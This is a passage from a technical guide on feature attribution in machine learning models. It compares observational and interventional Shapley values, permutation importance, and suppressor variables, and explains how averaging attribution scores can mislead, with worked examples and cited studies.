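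Reyero Lobo and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion on the second point. They prove that, under common assumptions about noise, permutation importance is zero exactly when the input adds nothing to the others. But their proof applies to the best possible model and excludes inputs that are exact copies of others. The model in the guide's example doesn't depend only on useful inputs. A model that always output 0 would be just as accurate, and both of its importance scores would be 0. Permutation importance can therefore describe the data well if the model is close to ideal, but you can't tell from the score alone whether it is.

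## Related inputs and inputs unrelated to the label

Many of a model's inputs are related to one another. Blood pressure tends to rise with age, for example, and heavier people tend to have larger waists. The scores of related inputs depend heavily on how a method fills in the inputs it leaves out. The two common ways to do this can lead to different conclusions about whether an input contributed at all.

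### Two ways to fill in absent inputs

Let x be the input to explain and S the set of features that are present. The *observational* value function fills in the absent features with values that occur alongside the present ones:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ].

The *interventional* value function fills them in from the whole dataset, regardless of the present ones:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ],

where X_R stands for the absent features. Suppose a model uses height and weight, only height is present, and the person is two metres tall. The observational function averages the model's output over the weights of people who are two metres tall. The interventional function averages it over everyone's weight. Conditional and marginal SAGE, from the previous section, differ in the same way.

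For a linear model, f(x) = b + β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d, the interventional Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ),

where μᵢ is the input's average. The observational value also depends on the other inputs. For two jointly normal inputs with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the first input's value is

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂),

and swapping the 1s and 2s gives the value for the second. The observational and interventional values agree when ρ is 0.

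In the previous section's SAGE example, the model outputs x₁ and never uses x₂, and the two inputs have a correlation of 0.6. If both equal 1, the interventional values are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, but the observational values are 0.7 and 0.3. As with conditional SAGE, x₂ gets credit because it helps to predict x₁, which the model does use.

This doesn't violate Shapley's dummy property, which applies to the value function, not the model. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore proposed a stricter version, which requires a score of zero for any input the model's output doesn't depend on. Interventional values satisfy it.

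Attribution methods that fill in one feature without regard to the others can query the model on impossible inputs. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives*, give the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy status. Filling in one without regard to the other can produce a pregnant man. The model's output for that input affects the score, even though no training example constrained it.

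Readers may not be able to tell from a method's name which value function it uses. The 2017 paper that introduced SHAP defined the observational version, then approximated it with the interventional version because the latter is easier to compute. This is one reason Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting the value function alongside any heat map or ranking.

### True to the model or true to the data

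In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that neither value function is better in general. They call interventional scores "true to the model" and observational scores "true to the data". In one of their examples, the model is x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ and every input equals 1. The interventional scores are 1, 2 and 3 regardless of the correlations between inputs. If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.9, the observational scores are 1, 2.45 and 2.55, because credit is split between related inputs.

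They then used US health survey data on 25,535 people to train a linear model to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). BMI's interventional score was therefore zero, but its observational score was not, because BMI is correlated with features the model uses. Including BMI in the explanation also made the other four features look less important, although the model was the same. An observational score therefore depends partly on which unused features the analyst includes.

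The interventional scores for this model are also easy to misread. Higher blood pressure and a larger waist lowered the predicted risk of death. This is true of the model, but it would be wrong to conclude that high blood pressure protects people. The scores may be negative because both measurements are related to age, which the model already includes.

The case for interventional scores comes from a model of loan defaults. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by interventional and by observational Shapley values. They then replaced up to ten of the top features with their averages, one after another, and recorded the predicted log odds of default. The log odds fell much further with the interventional ranking than with the observational one.

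This result was guaranteed because the log odds in a logistic regression are linear in the features. Setting feature i to its average lowers the log odds by exactly βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is the interventional score, so no other ranking could do better. The experiment illustrates well what interventional scores mean, but it isn't independent evidence for them.

The case for observational scores comes from biology. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso model, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Lasso tends to keep only a few genes from a correlated group and may drop the causal ones. A dropped gene has an interventional score of zero, but its observational score includes some of the credit for the correlated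 genes that Lasso kept. At every point in the list, ranking genes by their average observational score found more of the 40 causal genes than ranking them by interventional score, and both rankings did better than a random one.

Most of this advantage disappeared with Elastic Net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. Elastic Net with interventional scores did about as well as Lasso with observational ones. Fitting Elastic Net took seconds, whereas estimating the quantities for the observational scores took six hours on a laptop, so it may be the easier option for a scientist who can choose the model. Neither approach can separate a causal gene from one that is merely correlated with it, because both split credit between the two.

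### Suppressor variables

An input can make predictions more accurate without being related to the label. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model can detect the disease better if it compares each reading with what is normal for the patient's age. Age is called a *suppressor variable* because it contains no information about the disease but helps the model remove irrelevant variation in blood pressure.

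Their simplest example has two inputs, with

X₁ = Y − X₂,

where Y is the label and X₂ is unrelated to it. The model X₁ + X₂ recovers Y exactly. Let Y and X₂ be independent standard normal variables, and take a case where both equal 1, so that X₁ is 0.

The interventional formula gives a score of 0 to X₁, the only input with any information about the label, and a score of 1 to X₂, which is unrelated to the label.

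The observational scores are 0.5 each. X₂ alone gives no information about Y, so the expected output is 0 when only X₂ is present. When only X₁ is present, the expected output is X₁/2, which is also 0 here. With both present, the output is 1. Whichever input is added second therefore contributes 1, and each input's average contribution over the two orders is 0.5.

Scores that use the label also assign importance to X₂. Shuffling X₂ changes the model's output to Y − X₂ + X̃₂, where X̃₂ is the shuffled value. The error is then the difference between two independent standard normal variables, so the average squared error rises from 0 to 2.

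| | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance with the label | 1 | 0 |
| Interventional Shapley value when Y = 1 and X₂ = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Observational Shapley value when Y = 1 and X₂ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean absolute interventional value over all cases | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| Mean absolute observational value over all cases | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Permutation importance | 4 | 2 |
| Conditional SAGE | 0.75 | 0.25 |

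X₂ does contribute to accuracy. The best prediction from X₁ alone is X₁/2, which has an average squared error of 0.5, and adding X₂ reduces this to 0. But X₂ alone predicts Y no better than a constant. So an input's contribution to accuracy is not evidence that it is associated with the label.

The argument began in brain research, where scientists had long treated a classifier's weights as a map of where the brain does something. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two sensors. One records a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat, and the other only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so both get weights of the same size.

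The unrelated sensor can get the larger weight. In another of their examples, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and the second has almost none (0.04). The best linear combination of the two has a correlation of 0.92 with the class and gives the second channel twice the weight of the first.

They contrast two people who might use such a model. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know which parts of the brain produce the signal, so a large weight on the heartbeat sensor could lead to a serious mistake. The weights suit an engineer building a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate, because the engineer needs accurate predictions and should keep the heartbeat sensor.

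### The statistical association property

An attribution method has the *statistical association property* if every input to which it gives a significantly non-zero score is statistically associated with the label. In symbols, for an input Xⱼ with score eⱼ,

eⱼ indicates importance ⇒ Xⱼ and Y are not independent.

*GECOBench* (2024), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, uses the same definition. The definition restricts only nonzero scores, so a method may give zero to an input that is associated with the label. A method that gave every input zero would satisfy it, which is why Haufe and colleagues call the property necessary but not sufficient for the usual purposes of explanations.

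Most popular attribution methods give credit to features that are unrelated to the label. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for a classification problem in which one feature contains the signal plus noise and the other, the suppressor, contains only related noise. In one of their settings, the best weights are 0.70 for the informative feature and −0.71 for the suppressor. Gradients, LIME, integrated gradients, permutation importance and both kinds of SHAP value all credit the suppressor. So do counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to the input that would change the prediction.

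A few methods gave the suppressor exactly zero, and all of them use correlations in the training data. The simplest is *Pattern*, which Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues had proposed for linear models. It scores each input by its covariance with the model's output. In the example above, the output is Y, so X₁ scores 1 and X₂ scores 0. Brain researchers still use Pattern. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applies it to connections between brain regions and justifies it with the same example of a signal minus noise.

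However, Pattern measures association with the prediction, which matches association with the label only if the model is good. In the previous section, the label was x₁ but the model output x₁ + x₂, where x₂ was pure noise. The covariance of x₂ with that output is 1, so Pattern would give x₂ a nonzero score. Like observational Shapley values, Pattern can also give nonzero scores to inputs the model doesn't use. If the model outputs x₁, and x₂ has a correlation of 0.6 with x₁, then x₂ gets a score of 0.6.

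In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) tested the methods on artificial images of 64 pixels. The class affected two patches on the left, and a distracting pattern unrelated to the class affected the upper left and upper right. Even when the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, most methods highlighted the upper right, which contained no information about the class. Permutation importance and one form of layer-wise relevance propagation scored it much higher than the lower left, where the distracting pattern did not overlap the class signal.

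Pattern did best, separating class-related pixels from the rest almost perfectly, while LIME and permutation importance did only slightly better than chance. The comparison favors Pattern because the benchmark counts a pixel as important if it is associated with the class, and Pattern measures almost exactly that. The pixels in the upper right that the benchmark treats as unimportant did help the classifier.

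Requiring each input to be associated with the label on its own also excludes too much. Suppose two inputs are each +1 or −1 at random, and the label is their product. Neither input alone is associated with the label, so a method with the statistical association property must score both at zero, even though together they determine the label. Martin and Haufe (2026) accept this point in *cc-Shapley*, although their example uses values of 0 and 1, which make each input informative on its own.

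One purpose that Haufe and colleagues list is finding diseases caused by complex interactions between genes, and they call the property necessary for such discoveries. But a method with the property would miss an interaction if none of the genes involved were individually associated with the disease. In most real interactions, at least one gene probably is, but that is an assumption about the data.

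### Whether the model uses a suppressor

One reply is that the model uses X₂, so a score faithful to the model should reflect that. Chen and colleagues take this position in the loan example and consider it right for most applications, because the aim is usually to explain the model itself.

The reply is correct about the function X₁ + X₂. If X₂ changes by 1 and X₁ stays the same, the output changes by 1. If the sensor for X₂ broke and always returned 0, the model would output X₁, and its average squared error would rise from 0 to 1, which is no better than always predicting 0. A developer who removed X₂ because its score was zero would soon see the error rise.

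Haufe and colleagues question what "using a feature" means. The output equals Y, which is independent of X₂, and they say that intervening on X₂ would not change it. Their claim is true if X₁ responds to the intervention, as it would when a patient ages. X₁ then falls by 1 when X₂ rises by 1, and the output stays the same. The claim is false if someone changes only the value of X₂ that the model receives, for example by mistyping the patient's age.

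Their stronger argument, in the April 2026 version, is that explaining the model's function alone is not enough for three common uses of the scores: diagnosing faults in models and data, making scientific discoveries, and choosing what to change in the world.

Their example for diagnosis is a hiring model that gives weight to a protected attribute. The model may be exploiting the attribute or removing its influence from other inputs. Suppose Y is an applicant's ability, X₁ is a test score, and X₂ is the amount by which the test understates the ability of the applicant's group. The model adds X₂ to X₁, so its predictions don't favour any group. If a regulator saw X₂'s high attribution score and ordered X₂ removed, the best remaining model would predict X₁/2, or (Y − X₂)/2, which would penalise the group whose ability the test understates.

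The attribution score still has some use for the regulator. Two applicants with the same test result get different predictions if they belong to different groups, and the law may forbid this regardless of the reason. The score shows this difference in treatment, but not whether the difference makes the outcome more or less fair.

The problem is more direct in scientific discovery, where a researcher looking for the cause of the disease in the blood pressure example might start investigating age. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a similar case in lending, where age looks important only because the model uses it to correct other variables that do predict default.

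Even a feature that is not a suppressor can be a poor target for intervention. In the example, changing either X₁ or X₂ in the world would not affect Y, because Y is a cause of X₁ and not the other way round. Similarly, treating a symptom may lower the predicted risk of a disease without affecting the disease. Chen and colleagues' loan experiment identified changes that would make the model's prediction more favourable, which is useful to an applicant who wants the loan, but it did not test whether those changes would make the applicant more likely to repay.

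*Feature salience* (2026) extends the argument to detecting shortcuts such as watermarks. A method usually scores well on faithfulness tests if it highlights inputs whose removal makes the model less accurate. Removing a suppressor also makes the model less accurate, so a high score doesn't show that the method can distinguish a shortcut from a suppressor.

These objections show that a model-only score is unsuitable for the three purposes, but not that it is wrong about the model. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) treats credit for a suppressor as a false positive, which is fair only if the score was supposed to indicate an association with the label.

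Wilming, Budding and colleagues accept that an input's influence on the output may be useful for debugging, but argue that related inputs cannot vary separately in reality, so changing one at a time gives limited insight into how the model behaves in normal use. They suggest keeping only the inputs that a conventional method highlights and that are also associated with the label. In the example, this would leave X₁ and hide the model's dependence on X₂. Reporting influence on the output and association with the label side by side would preserve more information. It would show that the output changes with X₂ but X₂ is unrelated to the label, which clearly describes a suppressor.

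### Using causal knowledge

Martin and Haufe try to give a suppressor no credit while still allowing for combinations of inputs. In their main example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading is

85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate intake + 40 (if the patient has diabetes) + noise,

where the noise has a standard deviation of 10, and 15% of patients have diabetes. Breakfast has no effect on diabetes, but it does affect how to interpret the reading. If the reading is 130, the probability of diabetes is about 99% after a carbohydrate intake of 20, and less than 0.1% after an intake of 110.

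Glucose is a *collider*, a common effect of breakfast and diabetes. The two causes are independent across all patients but related among patients with the same glucose reading. A large breakfast "explains away" a high reading, making diabetes less likely, so observational Shapley values tend to be negative for high carbohydrate intake. A careless reader might conclude that a big breakfast prevents diabetes.

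Their remedy, cc-Shapley, changes how the other features enter the calculation. The ordinary observational contribution of Xⱼ to a set S is E[Y | Xⱼ, S] − E[Y | S]. Martin and Haufe replace it with

E[ Y | Xⱼ, do(S) ] − E[ Y | do(S) ],

where *do(S)* means that someone sets the features in S from outside, which cuts them off from their usual causes. If an experimenter fixed the patient's glucose with an infusion, the reading would reveal nothing about breakfast or diabetes. Breakfast would then be unrelated to diabetes even at a given reading, so it scores 0.

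One drawback of cc-Shapley is that its scores may not sum to the output. When X₁ = Y − X₂ and both Y and X₂ equal 1, it gives 0.5 to X₁ and 0 to X₂. These scores fall short of the output of 1 because no input receives the half that would otherwise go to X₂. The formula also explains the best possible prediction of the label, not the output of a particular trained model. Finally, the method requires a diagram of which variables cause which. Data alone generally cannot supply one, and it is hard to imagine what it would look like for the pixels of an X-ray.

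### Shuffling related inputs

Permutation importance has the same weakness as the interventional value function. Shuffling one input while leaving the related ones in place creates combinations that never occurred in training, so the model has to *extrapolate*. Hooker and Mentch show that this can change the ranking of inputs considerably. (Tests that hide inputs and watch the prediction run into it too.)

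One simulation used ten inputs and a label that was a weighted sum of them plus a little noise. The first five inputs all had a weight of 1, so they should have been equally important. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, random forests and neural networks ranked both above the other three, and often above an input with a weight of 1.2. Plain linear models kept the inputs in the right order.

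A smaller simulation shows why. The label was x₁ plus noise, x₂ had no effect on it, and the two inputs had a correlation of 0.9. Where there was plenty of data, the random forest's predictions correctly did not depend on x₂. But the training data had almost no examples with a large x₁ and a small x₂. For such a point, some trees predicted the average label of examples where both inputs were large, and others predicted the average label of examples where both were small. The prediction therefore changed with x₂, so shuffling x₂ made x₂ look important.

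In this case the score is arguably faithful to the forest, because the forest's output does depend on x₂ in the empty regions. However, the score is a poor guide to how the forest behaves on realistic inputs.

Hooker and Mentch recommend alternatives to permutation importance that stay close to real data. One draws new values of the input from its distribution given the other inputs. Another trains a new model without the input, and a third trains one after shuffling the input. In data on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature was important according to ordinary permutation importance but quite unimportant after retraining on shuffled data. Temperature may still affect cycling, since other inputs may carry the same information.

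The alternatives therefore measure something different. For a linear model, the average permutation importance of input j is 2βⱼ² times the variance of the input. The conditional version is 2βⱼ² times the variance that remains once the other inputs are known. In the ten-input simulation, the conditional importance of x₁ falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when its correlation with x₂ rises from 0 to 0.9. The model's formula is the same, but x₁ now adds little information beyond x₂. To measure the pair's combined importance, Hooker and Mentch advise removing or shuffling both inputs and retraining.

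Drawing from a conditional distribution is difficult because analysts rarely know it. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose a restricted form of shuffling:

1. Convert every feature to a bell-shaped scale according to the rank of its values.
2. Predict the feature of interest from the others on this scale.
3. Shuffle only the prediction errors among the examples.
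4. Add the shuffled errors back to the predictions and convert the results to the original scale.

The last step keeps every new value within the range of the data. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new points follow the same distribution as the real ones if the features are jointly normal on the bell-shaped scale. Real features may not meet this condition.

They tried the method on the Boston Housing data, which has 506 records and 13 features. One model was a linear regression that included products of pairs of features. Unrestricted shuffling of ZN, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised the model's average squared error by about 220. The house prices have a variance of only 84, so the model did far worse on the shuffled data than always guessing the mean price would have. With restricted shuffling, the importance of ZN fell to 0.72, and the most important features were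 access to motorways and the property tax rate.

SHAP values had the same problem. For one house with a predicted price of 6.0 (in thousands of dollars), the tax rate got a score of 448. The calculation had included invented houses, one with a predicted price of about −1,000. Scores for motorway access went as low as about −400, so large positive and negative contributions mostly cancelled out. These numbers all correctly describe the fitted formula, but they wouldn't help someone who wanted to know why the house was cheap.

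The damage depends on the model. Hooker and Mentch found that plain linear models were unaffected, but this regression multiplies features together, and those products grew very large for unrealistic combinations. On the same data, a random forest was much less affected. A neural network kept roughly the same ranking, although unrestricted shuffling made motorway access look about four times as important as restricted shuffling did.

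Suppressors still get credit under restricted shuffling. In the example X₁ = Y − X₂, half the variance of X₂ remains once X₁ is known, so the importance of X₂ falls from 2 to 1. The importance of X₁ falls from 4 to 2. Even though all the new points are realistic, X₂ still gets half as much credit as X₁, despite being unrelated to the label.

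## Averaging scores over many inferences

A hospital may want to know how much its cancer model relies on X-rays in general, and a scientist may want one ranking of genes for a whole group of patients. Neither can get this from the scores for a single inference, so people average scores over many inferences. The average depends on what varied between the scores, and on whether the analyst first took absolute values or converted the scores to percentages.

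### What the average is over

| What changes between the scores | What the average estimates |
|---|---|
| The input | How one model treats a population of inputs |
| The random subsets or orders used to estimate a score | The exact score for one input |
| The output the model happens to generate | A source's contribution over all the answers the model might give |
| The training run | What a training procedure tends to produce |

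The simplest case is averaging repeated estimates for one input. *Dr. SHAP-AV*, for example, samples random orders of the input features, and the average of the resulting estimates converges to the exact Shapley value as the number of samples grows.

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, and each answer is a different target for attribution. Suppose an image raises the probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.7 and lowers that of "no" from 0.5 to 0.3. If the target is the log-probability of the answer, leave-one-out gives the image a score of 0.34 when the model answers "yes" and −0.51 when it answers "no". The average over many sampled answers is 0.7 × 0.34 − 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.08. This equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers with and without the image, which SHAP-KL is based on. The average measures how much the image changed the answers but not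 in which direction.

Attribution scores averaged over training runs can misrepresent the model in use. Suppose two inputs carry the same information, and each run produces a model that uses only one of them. Each input then gets about half the credit on average, although no single model uses both.

### Signed, absolute and squared averages

If a source scores 0.4 in one inference and −0.4 in another, its signed average is 0 and its mean absolute value is 0.4. The signed average measures the source's net effect on predictions. It also suits label-based scores such as SAGE, where help and harm should cancel. The mean absolute value measures how strongly the source moves the output in either direction.

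A signed average can also be zero regardless of how the model uses its inputs. The average of an observational value function over the whole population equals the model's mean output no matter which inputs are present, so every input's average Shapley value is 0. The signed average is informative for a subgroup, such as patients over 70, or with a fixed baseline, such as a black image.

*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) names the mean absolute value and the mean square as the two most common ways to summarise SHAP values. The mean square gives more weight to rare, large effects. If one source scores 0.1 in each of ten inferences, and another scores 1 in one inference and 0 in the other nine, both have a mean absolute value of 0.1, but their mean squares are 0.01 and 0.1 respectively.

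When scores vary both between repeated estimates for one input and between inputs, the order of averaging and taking the absolute value matters. Estimates of +0.1 and −0.1 for the *same* input suggest that the true score is close to 0, so the analyst should average them before taking the absolute value. Scores of +0.4 and −0.4 for *different* inputs may be real effects in opposite directions, and averaging them first would cancel them out.

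### Averages of shares

Many studies report each source's share of the total attribution. Suppose two inferences give these scores:

| | Source A | Source B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Inference 2 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 10% |
| Total | 0.91 | 0.19 | 83% |

The average of A's two shares is 50%, but A's share of the totals is 83%. The average counts both inferences equally, even though the sources barely moved the output in the second. The share of totals weights each inference by the size of its effects. The average may better describe a typical inference, while the share of totals better describes what drives the model's outputs overall.

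Parcalabescu and Frank average the text shares from single inferences to get a dataset-level score, and they justify this by the additivity of Shapley values. Additivity doesn't support this, because it concerns sums of scores, not averages of shares. In the table, adding the scores from the two inferences gives 0.91 for A and 0.19 for B, so A's share is 83%.

Taking absolute values can also make the average share differ from the share in the combined game. Suppose A scores 0.4 in one inference and −0.4 in another, while B scores 0.1 in both. A's share of the absolute scores is 80% in each inference, and so also on average. In the combined game A scores 0 and B scores 0.2, so A's share is 0%. An average share can still be a useful description, but it isn't the Shapley share of any combined game.

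*TokenShapley* (2025) adds up a context token's signed scores for all the tokens of a response. By additivity, this sum is the context token's score for the summed target. It then adds up the scores of the context tokens in a sentence, but additivity doesn't make this total equal to the score the sentence would get as a single player.

*Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* sums absolute values instead. If the audio raises the score of one generated token by 0.4 and lowers that of the next by 0.4, it contributes 0.8 to the total. The total therefore measures how much the audio changes the scores across the whole answer, but not whether it supports the answer on balance.

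*A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* divides all the scores for a question by the largest absolute score, because the scale of the outputs varies between models. This has no effect on the shares it then computes, because the divisor cancels out. Questions where the inputs had tiny effects still count as much as any others.

### Noise that looks like importance

Suppose a token's true score is 0, and its estimates are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of σ. The estimates average 0, but their absolute values average 0.80σ, because errors in both directions count as importance. Averaging the absolute values over more inferences brings the result closer to 0.80σ, not 0. The bias almost disappears for large scores. If the true score is 3σ, the absolute values average almost exactly 3σ.

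*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) notes that the absolute values of such estimates follow a folded normal distribution, which complicates tests that assume a normal one. The paper instead flips the sign of negative estimates and still treats them as normally distributed, at the risk that the true score has the opposite sign from its estimate.

Small errors can add up to a large share for a source with many tokens. Suppose an image has 100 patches that don't affect the output, and the text is a single phrase with a score of 0.5. If each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.01, the patches' absolute scores add up to about 0.80, and the image gets 61% of the total. Averaged over a million inferences, the image's share would still be 61%, even though the patches' signed scores would average 0. Taking 100 times as many samples per inference would cut the errors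 to a tenth and the image's share to 14%.

Parcalabescu and Frank sample only 2p + 1 subsets for an input with p tokens. They argue that more are unnecessary for a whole dataset because the fluctuations average out. Averaging does reduce the scatter, but it doesn't remove the upward bias. They also use about as many image patches as text tokens, so similar errors would add similar amounts to both totals and push the text share towards 50%. Some of the balance they found between text and images could therefore be noise, although they report that the number of subsets made very little difference for a whole dataset.

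The problem is more extreme in video models. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* tested VideoLLaMA3 on 50 questions from the EgoSchema dataset, with 180 frames per question. The questions averaged 24 words and their answer options 109. Video's share of the total attribution was 0.30, but it fell to 0.14 when each modality was scored by its average attribution per feature. The study used 5,000 subsets per question, a number chosen by checking the error on one question with a model that takes only 10 frames, so the error could be larger with 180.

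However, noise can't explain all of video's share. Masking the frames with negative scores for the correct answer raised VideoLLaMA3's accuracy on those questions from 70% to 82%, so the scores contained some real information. Video's share was also about the same for a model with 16 frames (0.11) as for one with 128 (0.12), so it didn't simply rise with the number of frames.

*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) corrects for the effect of token counts. It treats the image and the text each as a single player and computes their exact Shapley values, using the log-probability of the model's answer. It then multiplies all the image tokens' scores by one constant so that the ratio of the total image score to the total text score matches the ratio of the Shapley values. The ranking of tokens within each source stays the same. The ratio makes sense only if both Shapley values are positive.

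To correct squared scores, Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, splits the random draws into two independent halves, makes an estimate from each and multiplies the two estimates instead of squaring one. If the true value is 0, the product is positive as often as it is negative and averages 0. This correction doesn't work for absolute values.

More samples can't remove errors that come from fitting the model. *Inferring feature importance with uncertainties in high-dimensional data* (2021) reports a simulation in which a feature had no effect on the label, but the fitted model's SHAP values for it showed a downward trend. Computing those values more precisely would not bring their mean absolute value to zero. A loss-based score for the same feature had an interval, estimated from resampled data, of −0.031 to 0.004, which is consistent with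 no effect. However, the intervals for two features that did matter also included zero.

*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) computes a range of SHAP values and uses the smallest magnitude in the range as a pessimistic score. This lowered the scores of uninformative features with many possible values, which had inflated SHAP scores in Loecher's random forests. Unlike Loecher's correction, the method doesn't need SHAP values from held-out data.

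### When the average describes nobody

Suppose a model makes 90 correct predictions, in which the text scores 0.5 and the image 0.1, and 10 wrong ones, in which the text scores 0.1 and the image 0.5. The average score is 0.46 for the text and 0.14 for the image. A developer who used these averages to fix the errors might look at the text, even though the image contributed most to every error. Separate averages for correct and wrong predictions would show the image's role in the errors.

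The difference isn't always so large. On the caption benchmark VALSE, Parcalabescu and Frank found a correlation between correctness and the text share of about 0.02 for most models and tasks, and at most 0.12. But their text share ignores the signs of the scores, so it would not detect text that supported the right answer in one group and opposed it in the other.

An average score can hide large differences between classes. When the model LXMERT judged whether photographs matched captions, the text share was 35.5% for matching pairs and 62.8% for mismatched ones. Over equal numbers of both, the average is 49%, which looks almost balanced although neither group is. In a dataset with nine matching pairs for every mismatched one, the same model would average 38% and seem to favour images.

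Scores also vary within a group. Parcalabescu and Frank report a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points between samples. If LXMERT's text shares on VALSE were normally distributed around their average of 41.9% with that standard deviation, text would still get more than half of the attribution in about a quarter of samples.

Averaged heat maps have the same problem when the important object moves between images. In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) made images whose class depended on whether they contained one cross or two. The crosses could be anywhere, but a misleading marker was always in the same corner for a given class. To show what the models used, the researchers averaged the heat maps of 500 images from one class. Such an average concentrates attribution to the marker in one place but spreads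 attribution to the crosses thinly over the picture, so a model that relied equally on both would seem to rely mainly on the marker. For their measurements, they avoided this by comparing each heat map with the marked region of its own image.

### Intervals for one case

Dividing the data into ever smaller groups leaves few cases in each. Another approach is to estimate how the scores vary with a person's characteristics and give a range for each new case. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* does this for whole modalities:

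1. Split the data into two halves.
2. On one half, train a separate model for every subset of the modalities.
3. On the other half, compute each modality's Shapley value for the reduction in loss.
4. Fit curves that predict a low and a high quantile of these values from the features of a case.
5. Use the two curves as the ends of the interval for a new case.

The scores depend on the true label, so nobody can compute them for a new patient whose outcome is unknown. The interval predicts where the score will fall. A different model supplies the output for each subset, so the interval doesn't explain any single trained model.

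If the old and new cases come from the same distribution, the theory guarantees the chosen coverage, such as 95%, minus a correction for smoothing the curves. The guarantee extends to certain reweighted populations, including some subgroups, but not to each individual. Guarantees about choosing the best modalities need stronger assumptions, namely nearly independent modalities for classification and linear, normally distributed data for regression.

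One experiment divided images of handwritten digits into nine patches, which required a network for each of the 512 subsets of patches. The central patch had the highest average score, but when the method could choose only one patch per image, it chose a patch other than the central one for a noticeable fraction of images. The main experiments tested how well models predicted from the chosen modalities, not how often the intervals contained the actual scores.

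The method was also applied to 557 people in an Alzheimer's study, to find out which brain scans help to predict a score for memory and thinking. These are the p-values by sex:

| Scan | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Amyloid, a protein that builds up early in the disease | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Tau, a protein that usually appears later | 0.014 | 1.00 |
| Thickness of the cortex, from MRI | 0.0002 | 1.00 |

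An average over everyone would hide the difference between women and men. The test is one-sided, so a p-value of 1.00 means that a scan's fitted scores for men averaged well below zero, as they would if the scan made predictions worse. It doesn't mean that the scan had no effect. The test also treats the fitted scores as independent measurements, although they all come from one fitted curve, so the most extreme p-values probably overstate the certainty.

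### Intervals for an average

A 95% *confidence interval* for an average should contain the true average in 95% of repeated studies, and it narrows as the data grow. But an interval for one patient's score won't necessarily narrow, because patients differ.

Whitehouse and colleagues construct confidence intervals for mean absolute and mean squared SHAP values. They compute these values for the best possible prediction of the label from the inputs, not for the output of a particular trained model. When an analyst averages a fitted model's SHAP values, the model's errors carry over into the average, and the usual interval is too narrow or in the wrong place. Whitehouse and colleagues add terms that cancel the largest of these errors.

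The absolute value causes another difficulty because it has a sharp corner at zero, where many inputs' scores lie. The method replaces |φ| with |φ| tanh(β|φ|), which is smooth at zero and close to |φ| elsewhere, and lets β grow with the sample size so that the difference vanishes. It assumes that the label is bounded and that mixing features from different people doesn't create impossible combinations, as it would if one input were an exact copy of another.

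Gnasso's intervals are for a conditional version of SAGE that needs no labels, because its loss measures the distance from the model's own full output. The method fits the joint distribution of the inputs on part of the data, uses it to fill in absent inputs for the rest, and averages the resulting scores. The interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The proof requires continuous inputs, a sufficiently accurate estimate of how they are related, and scores that vary between cases. The scores of an input with no importance at all don't vary, so the theory fails when the hypothesis of zero importance is true. In simulations, however, the test wrongly rejected that hypothesis only 5% of the time.

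With 500 examples and five independent inputs, the 95% intervals contained the true importance in 91% to 96% of 100 simulated studies. Correlation made them much less reliable. When two inputs had a correlation of 0.6, coverage for one of them fell to 78%. At a correlation of 0.9, more data made the coverage worse:

| Examples | Actual standard deviation of the estimates | Reported standard error | Coverage of the 95% interval |
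|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 62% |
| 2,000 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 46% |

The intervals kept narrowing while the estimates stayed almost as scattered as before. Gnasso attributes this to errors in the fitted relationship between the inputs, which the standard error doesn't include. For correlations of about 0.9 or more, Gnasso recommends scoring the related inputs as a group or estimating the error by resampling. The 78% coverage at a correlation of 0.6 suggests that caution is needed well below 0.9.

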